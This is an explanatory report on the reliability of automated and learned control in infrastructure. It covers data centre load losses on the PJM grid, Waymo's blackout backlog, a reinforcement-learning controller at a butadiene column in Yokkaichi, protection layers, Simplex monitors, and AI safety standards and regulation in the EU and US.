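On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW of data centre demand moved to backup power after another fault on a 230 kV line. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) shows that this happened in two waves. The first removed 2,970 MW from the grid, which raised the voltage. About a minute later, the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW to switch to backup. (These preliminary figures add up to slightly more than the total.) The data centres in the second wave were therefore reacting to a disturbance that other data centres had caused. This time the demand returned within 30 minutes.

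PJM wrote in August that the grid had not had significant reliability problems. In November, while asking federal regulators for new rules, it described the same kind of event as a serious threat. Both descriptions can be true, because operators coped on the day but the loss was two and a half times as large as in 2024. PJM already serves about 10 GW of large computing sites and expects to add up to 30 GW by 2030.

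NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (May 2026) asks grid companies to take seven steps, including collecting data centres' protection settings, simulating how much demand a fault could remove, testing new sites before they open, and installing recorders. Grid companies must report their progress but face no penalty if they don't take the steps. The simulations address the main gap in earlier planning, which covered the sudden loss of large power stations but not of this much demand. The simulations can only be as accurate as the settings that data centres supply, so NERC also wants a new review when an owner changes those settings or uses the site for a different kind of computing.

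Binding rules are now on the way:

- **Texas:** The state regulator has approved rules that require data centres to ride through short disturbances, meaning that they must stay connected, as DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*, reported in July.
- **North America:** On 16 July, six days before the largest loss, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of 2026. The proposed standards passed their final industry ballot in October, according to Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November. Wharton's slides explain that NERC's first phase leaves out minimum ride-through requirements,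 which should follow in 2027.
- **PJM's region:** PJM (2026) has proposed its own ride-through requirements from 16 January 2027. Existing sites would have at least a year to comply.

Both NERC's standards and PJM's proposal apply only to sites of 50 MW or more, a threshold that may be too high. If 60 data centres shed 1,500 MW in 2024, they averaged 25 MW each. Some might still be covered, because several buildings can count as one site, but a rule based on the size of each site can miss the combined danger from many smaller ones. In May, NERC was considering a threshold of 20 MW.

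### Waymo's queue for human help

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic signals across the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos crowded the junction outside his apartment.

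Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains the problem. The company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Many requests for confirmation arrived close together, a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo does not give the number of requests, the waiting times or the number of staff on duty.

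A hypothetical example shows how such a backlog can form. Suppose a fleet has 500 cars and 20 remote workers, and each answer takes a minute. On an ordinary day each car requests help about once every 50 minutes of driving, so about ten requests arrive per minute. If they arrive independently, more than 20 will arrive in only about one of every 600 minutes, so the company seems to have plenty of staff.

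During a blackout, all the cars begin asking more often. Once every worker is busy, the number of stopped cars settles at

stopped cars = 500 − 20 × T

where T is the average number of minutes a car drives between requests. This is because 20 cars set off again each minute and each then drives for T minutes, so 20 × T cars are moving at any time.

| Driving time between requests | Requests per minute at first | Cars stopped | Length of each stop |
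|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 10 | about 10 | 1 minute |
| 20 minutes | 25 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 50 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 100 | 400 | 20 minutes |

When cars ask for help every 10 minutes, about 190 are stopped after the first 10 minutes. The calculation leaves out two effects that make the queue worse. Stopped cars block junctions, which may confuse other cars and lead to more requests. They can also block each other, so answering requests in order may not free any of them. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were trapping others, and that remote assistance may struggle to clear them if it handles each car separately.

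Mobile coverage was probably a constraint as well as staffing. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile networks. A car without a connection can't reach a remote worker, however many are on duty. Axios also warns that hundreds of stopped cars could block emergency routes after an earthquake or fire.

Waymo paused its service, directed the cars to pull over, and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began updating the whole fleet to give the cars information about regional power cuts and have them cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks at junctions that the company once considered worthwhile.

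### Other stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped at about the same time in Wuhan, China. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) cites the city's traffic police and reports that some passengers spent up to 90 minutes inside because they could not open the doors or were afraid to step into heavy traffic. The event shows that a fleet can stop together, but it was unclear whether a shared rule, a server or a network was responsible.

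Waymo had trouble in San Francisco again on 4 July, when some cars ran out of power near the Presidio, a large park, and had to be towed (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, adds that the stalled cars blocked traffic. A battery reserve that suits ordinary journeys can be too small for every car caught in the same traffic jam. This case is weaker evidence of synchronised control, because the crowd would have delayed any kind of car.

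By August, Waymo was operating in 15 US cities and its cars kept encountering situations they were not prepared to handle, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). A larger fleet runs into more of these situations, and each one can affect more cars.

### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on whether the controllers' response weakens or strengthens the condition that triggers it. When inverters disconnect at 50.2 Hz, the frequency falls, so with varied thresholds a few units can correct it before the rest disconnect. When generators disconnect at 49.5 Hz, the frequency falls further and pushes more of them past their limits. High voltage had the same effect on data centres in Virginia. In such cases, varied thresholds could turn one sudden loss into a chain of smaller ones, so it is safer for every unit to stay connected longer.

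| Remedy | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Varied thresholds or a gradual response | Inverters switch off between 50.25 and 51 Hz | Site visits, if owners have already installed the units |
| Riding through short disturbances | Data centres run on batteries for a moment, then return to the grid | More strain on equipment and a greater risk to the owner |
| Staggered return | 60 data centres reconnect one per minute | Some run on generators for an extra hour |
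| Limit on fleet size | 200 cars instead of 500 in the blackout example | Fewer rides every day |
| Spare remote staff | 50 workers instead of 20 in the same example | About 40 have no requests to answer on an ordinary day |

The last two rows assume that cars ask for help every 10 minutes during a blackout. Either change would let workers keep up, but both are expensive ways to prepare for a rare event. Training other employees to help in an emergency would cost less than keeping 30 extra people on duty. This training would not help if the mobile network failed, so the cars also need a safe way to leave the road without instructions.

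Riding through looks like the best option for data centres, because the dips are so short and the batteries are already there. But the owner bears the risk of damaged equipment while everybody on the grid benefits, so few owners will do it voluntarily. PJM faced the same problem with wind and solar inverters that disconnected during minor disturbances, and approved voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. In its alert, NERC asks for improvements only up to what the equipment can withstand, which is fair for existing sites but gives manufacturers little reason to build tougher equipment.

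Staggering the return is cheap and useful in all three cases. NERC warns that a large amount of demand returning at once can also destabilize the grid, so it wants operators to agree in advance on how quickly large users may reconnect.

### The case for identical units

Identical units have advantages. Engineers can test one version thoroughly instead of testing dozens superficially, and 500 identical cars collect driving experience 500 times as fast as one. When something goes wrong, one correction can reach all of them. Waymo could begin a fleet-wide update within days of the blackout, while Germany, which had many types of inverter to correct, needed years and hundreds of thousands of changes.

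Waymo's 7,000 crossings are weaker evidence than they look, because they tested how a car handles a dark signal thousands of times but how the fleet and its remote staff handle a large blackout only once. By the 3/n rule for failure-free tests, an operator would need 300 blackouts without a backlog to show that fewer than one blackout in 100 would cause a backlog. No operator will see that many, so operators have to simulate the whole fleet, including the people and the mobile network.

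Germany's experience also shows that different products can react identically. The inverters came from many manufacturers, but a rule required them all to use the same threshold, so replacing half of them with another brand would not have helped. ENTSO-E's *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014) attributes the danger to a single threshold applying to a large number of units at the same time.

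Operators can therefore keep most of the benefits of uniformity by using the same program everywhere and varying only the settings that determine when it acts. For instance, a data centre's software might wait a random time of up to ten minutes before reconnecting. Engineers would test it at both ends of that range, or prove that it behaves safely at every value in the range. This adds some work, but far less than maintaining several different programs.

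Learned controllers make this harder because the point at which they react may not be a setting. Every copy of a frozen model will change its behaviour at the same input, and nobody may know which input that is until the whole fleet meets it. Random delays can still spread out the copies' actions where delay is safe, but they cannot correct a misjudgement that all the copies share. Developers can look for such points by connecting many simulated copies to one model of the grid or city and gradually increasing the disturbance.

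## A chemical plant controlled by reinforcement learning

Since 2022, a controller that learned by trial and error has set two valves on a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. There is only one such controller, so it doesn't pose the dangers of a large fleet, but the column contains butadiene, a flammable gas used to make synthetic rubber. Chemical plants have long guarded against unreliable controllers with separate layers of protection, and engineers can calculate how much extra risk those layers can offset.

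### Two valves and a liquid level

Distillation separates liquids that boil at different temperatures. The Yokkaichi column separates butadiene from hydrocarbons with very similar boiling points, so small disturbances can affect the separation. The liquid in the column has to stay near a set level, or the product becomes less pure. Some of the heat comes from steam, which costs money, and some from waste heat. A rain shower can suddenly cool the equipment and disrupt the distillation.

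According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators used to adjust the two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Attempts to automate this with conventional methods had failed, including advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to predict how the plant will respond, and formulas like the one for an engine's idling speed.

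In August 2020 the plant's owner, JSR, and Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, began a project to have a learned controller operate the valves. (JSR's rubber business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022.) Engineers first built a simulator of the column from its design data (Yokogawa, 2022). They then used the simulator to train the controller with FKDPP, a reinforcement learning algorithm that Yokogawa had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

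Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the institute, says designing the reward is the key to the method. In an invented example, the penalty might be the square of the level error in percentage points, plus 2 for each tonne of steam used per hour. An error of 3 points with 4 tonnes of steam gives a penalty of 9 + 8 = 17, while an error of 1 point with 6 tonnes gives 1 + 12 = 13, so the controller learns to hold the level tightly. If the engineers raise the steam penalty to 5 per tonne, the penalties become 29 and 31, and the controller learns to let the level drift to save steam.

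Engineers then checked the trained controller against past data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and against live data, with experienced operators judging its instructions. If they couldn't explain its behaviour, they went back to training it. For six months, operators reviewed each recommendation and typed in the ones they accepted. After that, the controller moved the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms and emergency shutdown stayed active, as did its interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions are met.

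### What the companies reported

The controller ran the valves for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Nobody had to take over, and all the product met its specification. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalls several calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

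Yokogawa (2023) reported that the controller handled outside temperatures that varied by about 40°C over the following year, and used 40% less steam than manual control. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. In 2026 Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the company, said the controller had run for more than four years without problems related to the model.

All of these results come from Yokogawa and its customer, and Yokogawa supported the Control Global article. The 40% saving applies only to the steam that operators had used to maintain the level. The comparison with manual control is fair, since conventional automation had failed, but it doesn't show how a better hand-written controller would have performed.

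There is less evidence about safety than about steam use. By the 3/n rule, 840 hours (35 days) without a dangerous fault are compatible with faults as often as every 280 hours, or about 12 days. Four years without one are compatible with a fault every 16 months. The four-year bound also assumes that the controller never changed, but the 35 days and the following four years appear to belong to different versions. Yokogawa's later account describes a new and more stable version that started in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown, although the 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown.

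### Several learned controllers in one gas plant

Yokogawa announced a larger installation on 29 October 2025, according to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025). At the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several learned controllers jointly run a unit that removes acid gases such as hydrogen sulphide. An amine solution absorbs the gases, and steam then heats it to drive them out so that the plant can reuse the solution.

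Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports initial reductions of 10–15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in electricity use. These figures come only from Yokogawa, since the Aramco executive quoted in the announcement gives none. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

Several controllers can cause a problem that none of them would cause alone. Suppose the unit needs at least 85% of its normal cleaning capacity, and that capacity is proportional to the amine flow multiplied by the steam flow. If one controller cuts the amine flow by 10%, or another cuts the steam flow by 10%, capacity falls to 90%, which is safe. If both make their cuts at once, capacity falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and the gas leaves with too much hydrogen sulphide. Training the controllers together would expose this problem if the simulator represents the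 interaction correctly. Yokogawa describes the controllers as coordinated but does not explain how.

### Layers of protection

The general safety standard IEC 61508 has a companion, IEC 61511, for chemical plants, refineries and similar sites. *AI at work* (2021) notes that IEC 61511 covers only the process industry. Its central idea is that a dangerous event should happen only if several protection layers fail.

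Suppose the liquid level in a column should be 50%. Ordinary control keeps it there by adjusting the valves. If the level reaches 70%, an alarm sounds and an operator has to act. If it reaches 90%, a separate automatic system, with its own sensor, logic and valves, shuts the process down. The last layer is a spring-loaded relief valve, which opens if the pressure gets too high and needs no software.

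Engineers estimate the risk by multiplying. Suppose ordinary control causes a dangerous rise in level once in ten years. The operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in 10, and the automatic shutdown fails one time in 100. Leaving out the relief valve, the frequency of accidents is

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

or one accident in 10,000 years.

The figure for the shutdown system depends partly on how often staff test it. If a shutdown valve gets stuck about once in 50 years and staff test it every year, a stuck valve will go unnoticed for half a year on average. The chance that the valve is stuck at a random moment is therefore about 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, or one in 100. If staff test it only every four years, the chance rises to one in 25.

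Now suppose a learned controller causes the dangerous rise ten times as often.

| Dangerous rise in level | Operator fails | Shutdown fails | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | Once in 10,000 years |
| Once a year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | Once in 1,000 years |
| Once a year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | Once in 10,000 years |

The barriers still work, but the plant has ten times as many accidents. To return to the original risk, the owner could make the shutdown system ten times as reliable, or about one integrity level higher. The owner could also add another independent barrier or show that the learned controller fails less often. Showing that the controller causes a dangerous rise no more than once in ten years would take 30 years of operation without a dangerous rise.

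IEC 61511 limits how reliable engineers can claim ordinary control is, whether a person wrote it or a computer learned it. According to Kenexis, a safety consultancy, they may not assume it causes dangerous failures less often than 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once in 11 years, unless they treat the controller as a safety system and develop it accordingly. Kenexis adds that when ordinary control serves as a barrier against some other fault, they may count it as reducing the risk by a factor of 10 at most, and must check whether a single cause could produce the fault and disable the barrier. These limits suit learned controllers well because they don't depend on anyone's confidence in the software. But they only cap what engineers may claim, and a new learned controller could easily cause dangerous failures more often than once in 11 years.

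The multiplication is also less exact than it looks. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* examined such calculations for British fuel tanks. The regulator had asked 15 similar sites to do them and was worried by the inconsistent results. A learned controller adds another uncertain number to the calculation.

### The Simplex architecture

An automatic shutdown stops production, so plants want a milder response to a controller that is performing badly. The Simplex architecture provides one by switching to a simpler controller. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha and describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides based on Sha's, shows its three parts: a complex controller that performs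 better but is less reliable, a simple controller that is highly reliable but performs less well, and a monitor that switches between them. The main attraction, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out, is that fewer parts of the system have to be highly trusted.

The switch has to happen before the plant reaches its limit, because valves and liquids take time to respond. Engineers therefore work backwards from the limit. Suppose the level must never exceed 90%, and call the current level h and its rate of rise r, in percentage points per minute. The simple controller can reduce the rate of rise by 0.5 every minute. Like a braking car, the level then travels a distance that grows with the square of its speed, in this case r² points. The simple controller can therefore keep the level within the limit if

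h + r² ≤ 90

This defines the safe region. A level of 80% is inside it if the liquid is rising at 2 percentage points a minute, but outside it at 4 percentage points a minute.

The monitor checks only once a minute, so it also has to allow for the worst the learned controller could do before the next check. If the valves can increase the rate of rise by at most 0.5 in that minute, the level will be at most h + r + 0.25 and the rate at most r + 0.5. The monitor therefore switches if

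h + r + 0.25 + (r + 0.5)² > 90

| Rate of rise, points per minute | Highest level the simple controller can recover from | Level above which the monitor switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 89.5% |
| 1 | 89% | 86.5% |
| 2 | 86% | 81.5% |
| 4 | 74% | 65.5% |

If the plant starts in the safe region, the level can never pass 90%. The monitor leaves the learned controller in charge only when the plant will still be in the safe region at the next check. Otherwise, it switches to the simple controller, which can still recover. This holds however the learned controller chooses its settings, so engineers don't need the proofs about the network itself that researchers attempted for ACAS Xu.

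They also need a rule for switching back, or control could pass back and forth every few minutes. For example, the learned controller might return only after the level has stayed between 45% and 55% for half an hour and an operator has agreed.

ISO and IEC recommend this kind of calculation in their technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). They explain that fixed limits on a controller's output usually don't suit systems with inertia, because the plant keeps moving after the output changes. If the limits are too tight, the learned controller merely imitates the limiter, so there is no point in using it. A method based on the safe region interferes less, though the region is usually conservative because it allows for the worst case.

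Yokkaichi has some of the same features. The learned controller works within rule-based limits, and operators can stop it and return to the ordinary control system. According to the companies, though, the operators have to make the switch themselves. Conventional automation could not manage these valves, so returning to ordinary control means that people must again adjust them every 15 minutes, with much less recent practice after four years of automatic operation.

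### Does a monitor make the learned controller harmless?

If every assumption in the example holds, a controller that set the valves at random could not push the level past 90%. It would still waste steam and spoil the product, but it no longer seems dangerous. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), this conclusion holds only if the monitor can intervene in every way the complex component can fail. Otherwise, that component must still meet some of the safety requirements. The torque monitor in cars does not meet this condition because it ignores a loss of power. A monitor in a chemical plant can fail to meet it in at least four ways.

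The monitor may receive wrong data. If the level gauge sticks at 50%, the monitor calculates a rate of rise of zero and classifies the plant as safe, while the learned controller keeps filling the column. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) notes that engineers usually detect the loss of a function more easily than a wrong output. Similarly, a gauge that goes dead is easier to notice than one that sticks at a normal reading.

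This happened without any machine learning in December 2005 at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a gauge stuck while petrol was flowing into a tank, so the alarms that relied on it never sounded. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it didn't work because nobody had fitted the padlock that was needed to hold its test lever in the right position. The tank overflowed, and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people.

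Sharing a sensor between layers greatly raises the accident rate calculated earlier. Suppose the gauge fails dangerously once in ten years. If the alarm uses the same gauge, only the shutdown system is left, and the accident rate rises from one in 10,000 years to one in 1,000. If the shutdown system uses it too, every such failure gets past all three layers, leaving only physical relief. The monitor therefore needs its own sensor, preferably of a different type. It could also compare the level reading with the flow in and out of the column, since a reading that stays at 50% while more liquid enters than leaves must be wrong.

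The second weakness is that the safe region is calculated from a model of the plant, which can be wrong. Suppose deposits have slowed the outlet valve, so the simple controller can reduce the rate of rise by only 0.25 a minute instead of 0.5. The stopping distance doubles to 2r². If the level is 81.5% and rising at 2 points a minute, the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge. A minute later, in the worst case, the level is 83.75% and rising at 2.5 points a minute. The simple controller takes over, but the level climbs another 12.5 points, to 96.25%.

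If engineers use the same simulator to train the controller and to calculate the safe region, an error in the simulator affects both. The controller may then be most likely to go wrong in the same conditions as the monitor. Engineers can allow a margin for slow valves, time the real valves regularly, and recalculate the region after every modification. Yokogawa reported that a learned controller still performed well after maintenance, but that does not show that a safe region calculated before the maintenance is still valid.

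Frequent shutdowns are a third problem. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes emergency shutdowns as costly and disruptive. Shutdowns can also be dangerous, because restarting a plant takes it through unusual conditions. In 2005 a distillation column at BP's Texas City refinery overflowed during a restart, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. Machine learning played no part in that accident either.

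Suppose a monitor checks the plant once a minute and wrongly shuts it down once in 100,000 checks, or about five times a year. If one restart in 10,000 leads to a serious accident, the restarts alone cause about one accident every 2,000 years, five times the rate that the protection layers were supposed to achieve. Simplex reduces this risk by switching to the simple controller first and shutting the plant down only if that fails. But operators who see many false alarms may be tempted to disable the monitor or widen its limits.

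Finally, a plant can be damaged slowly while every measurement stays within its limits. An operator who moves a valve every 15 minutes moves it about 35,000 times a year, so a valve that lasts for a million movements would last about 28 years. A controller that moved it every minute would move it 525,600 times a year and wear it out in under two years. The level might be steadier than ever, and the monitor would detect no problem until the valve stuck.

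Butadiene can slowly form a solid called popcorn polymer, which keeps growing and can burst steel pipes. In 2019 it ruptured a disused length of pipe at a butadiene plant in Port Neches, Texas, and the plant exploded. Learned control played no part in that accident, but a controller rewarded for saving steam could settle on temperatures or flows that are acceptable at any given moment and harmful over months. Engineers would have to add up valve movements and hours at each temperature, set limits on the totals, and keep inspecting the equipment.

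A Simplex monitor therefore protects only against the hazards that engineers accounted for when they defined the safe region, and only while the sensors and model are accurate. This is still a large gain, because a few valves and gauges are much easier to check than a learned controller, but the hazard analysis should still cover the learned controller.

### What ISO and IEC recommend

ISO/IEC TR 5469 advises developers to build a system that tolerates failures rather than only trying to improve the AI. It suggests three arrangements, which developers can combine: a backup that uses no AI, a supervisor that keeps the AI's actions within a safe set, and several AI components that vote. A monitor may itself be a learned component, but the developer then has to consider how independent it is from the component it checks. TR 5469 recommends voting components that differ in training data, hardware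 and sensors. It also suggests including rare but dangerous events in the test data more often than they occur in reality.

How much assurance a component needs depends partly on its usage level. The examples here apply the levels to a distillation column.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, can make automatic decisions | Decides when to shut the column down |
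| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, makes no automatic decisions | Checks whether a shutdown valve is becoming slow |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop a safety-related system | Suggests shutdown thresholds during design |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Moves the valves, and so changes how often the shutdown system has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough not to affect it | Predicts next month's demand for butadiene |

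The other factor is the technology class. Existing safety standards are enough to develop and check Class I components, but Class II components need additional methods. ISO and IEC knew of no adequate set of methods for Class III components at levels A to C. They consider deep learning models likely to be Class II or III. At level D, ordinary risk reduction is enough for any class. Level D is also the only level where they allow a component to keep learning in use.

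The difference between C and D therefore matters, and developers have a reason to prefer D. As an example of level C, ISO and IEC give a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. By that test, a learned valve controller like the one at Yokkaichi belongs at level C, even though a separate shutdown system backs it up.

Flehmig and colleagues assign level D to their own system, which forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread inside a ship during refuelling. They argue that the emergency shutdown is independent and works regardless of the forecast. But the forecast is meant to let operators act early and avoid a shutdown, so it changes how often the shutdown system has to act. The two systems also share sensor data. Level C looks more accurate, and it would rule out the online learning that they mention as an advantage of level D.

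KAN, a German body that deals with workplace safety standards, objected in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* that the usage levels in the draft of TR 5469 ignore the actual risk from the whole system. A learned controller on a water tank and one on a butadiene column could both be level C, though a failure of the second could kill people. Developers would still need the hazard analysis and protection-layer calculation from IEC 61511 to distinguish the two risks.

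TR 5469 only gives guidance, but its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will set requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, the first part covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. The second category would cover the arrangement at Yokkaichi. The series also considers how security threats can affect safety, according to the British standards body BSI. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples, and the comment period for its draft closed on 11 April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the standard as under development.

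## Laws and official guidance for AI in essential services

Technical standards such as IEC 61511 and ISO/PAS 8800 bind a company only if a law, a regulator or a customer requires it to follow them. The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for AI whose failure could endanger people. The United States has no equivalent federal law, and its agencies use existing powers to regulate AI in aviation, road vehicles and electricity.

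### When infrastructure AI is high-risk in the EU

The AI Act's strictest requirements, short of a ban, apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can fall into this category because its use is listed as high-risk. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the listed uses include safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a gas boiler, that needs an outside assessment before sale.

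Both routes depend on what counts as a safety component. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for convenience or better performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

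The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply these tests to household gas appliances. AI that adjusts combustion to save energy is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion, even though the AI has no safety function. AI that only plans when to heat the house is not a safety component, because a failure would leave the house cold or raise the heating bill.

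The infrastructure examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page are harder to reconcile. AI that looks for anomalies in grid data to support shutdown decisions is in scope, but AI that warns the control room of a coming power cut is not, because it is one precaution among several. AI that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes is also out of scope. The Commission accepts that a bad forecast could mislead electricity traders and affect grid stability, but sees no direct link between the system and the harm.

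The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not have applied to MCAS or the UK flight-plan system.

### What high-risk status requires

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the training and test data, and write technical documentation. The system must keep logs, let people oversee it effectively, and be suitably accurate, robust and secure. After release, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents. The deployer, such as a water company, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months.

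Providers of AI for the six infrastructure uses assess their own systems, without an outside body. The Act sets no maximum failure rate, so providers largely decide what is accurate enough. The Act is broader than the aviation standards but much less specific.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial, even if the system keeps learning in use. This resembles how US regulators let medical devices be retrained within approved limits, except that no regulator has to approve the limits for a self-assessed system.

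### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

None of these high-risk duties applied yet in December 2026. The July amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them:

| Systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including the six kinds of infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

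Other systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly.

The delay was mainly due to a lack of technical standards. Providers that follow the EU's official standards can presume they comply with the law, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. The Commission's guidelines were also unfinished. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026.

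### Why cars and aircraft follow a different route

Cars and aircraft already need approval from specialist authorities, which have their own technical rules and inspectors. To avoid a second, overlapping system, the *EU AI Act* determines whether a component is high-risk but does not apply its high-risk requirements directly. The Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new rules for the sector. Article 109 of the Act adds this instruction to the law on vehicle safety. In aviation, EASA has responded with its proposal on trustworthy AI.

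This arrangement lets one authority consider the learned component together with the brakes, sensors and monitors around it. But "take into account" leaves the Commission a lot of discretion, and the European Union says only that the new rules will come "in due course". The requirements are stricter for machinery, which the July amendments moved to the same route. The machinery rules must provide protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028.

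### Three systems under EU law

Suppose a neural network estimates how much air enters a car's engine, and the control unit uses the estimate to set the throttle and fuel. The network is meant to improve efficiency, but a wrong estimate could make the car surge or lose power while overtaking, so it is probably a safety component. Because cars need official approval, that would make it high-risk under product law. The network's detailed requirements will still come from vehicle law, which already covers software updates.

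The European Commission requires more than a theoretical possibility of danger. The independent torque monitor described earlier catches only excess torque, so the network's errors could still cause a loss of power, even though the carmaker might argue that the monitor makes them harmless. The draft guidelines also count chronic disease as harm to health, so they might cover a component that raises nitrogen oxide emissions, which the car industry's own hazard scales leave out.

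A learned controller that sets the chlorine dose in a water plant to save chemicals is probably high-risk. Water supply is on the list, and too little chlorine could leave dangerous bacteria in the water, so a failure would endanger health. Some doubt remains because the Act's preamble describes safety components in infrastructure as systems that the infrastructure can function without, and a plant may be unable to function without its dosing controller. The July amendment strengthens the case for including the controller by stating that AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component.

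The third system adjusts traffic lights to reduce queues. The European Commission puts such AI in scope and warns that a malfunction in a similar system could cause collisions or block ambulances. The same software would probably be out of scope if it only analysed traffic and left engineers to change the lights. A road version of SMART would probably be out of scope for the same reason, even if engineers relied on it heavily.

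| System | Probable status | Where its duties come from | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned air estimate in an engine | High-risk | Vehicle law | No date for the AI requirements |
| Learned chlorine controller | High-risk | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Optimiser that changes traffic lights | High-risk | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Optimiser that only advises engineers | Probably not high-risk | Mainly existing road and product law | Already in force |

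The list of infrastructure does not include chemical production, so a European version of the Yokkaichi controller would be high-risk only under product law, for example as a safety component of pressure equipment that needs an outside assessment. Otherwise it would not be classed as high-risk, despite the danger from butadiene.

### Existing powers in the United States

*Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines whether the FAA needed new powers to regulate AI. It lists possible uses of AI in air traffic control and on aircraft, then looks for laws that would let the agency control each one.

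Corrigan and colleagues concluded that the FAA probably had enough legal power to regulate AI in aviation. It can test and select air traffic systems, certify aircraft and their equipment, and approve pilot training, whatever technology is involved. They also argued that using existing agencies is faster than creating a new one, and that teaching aviation experts about AI is easier than teaching AI experts about every industry. They acknowledged that they are not aviation specialists and may have missed relevant powers.

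They found larger gaps in how the FAA used its powers:

- Its software assurance relied on repeatable results and complete traceability, which are difficult to apply to AI.
- Its software certification did not consider the quality of training data.
- Its rules did not clearly address systems whose decisions people cannot explain.
- It helped to develop and operate air traffic systems that it then certified itself.
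- It did not appear to employ the AI experts it would need.

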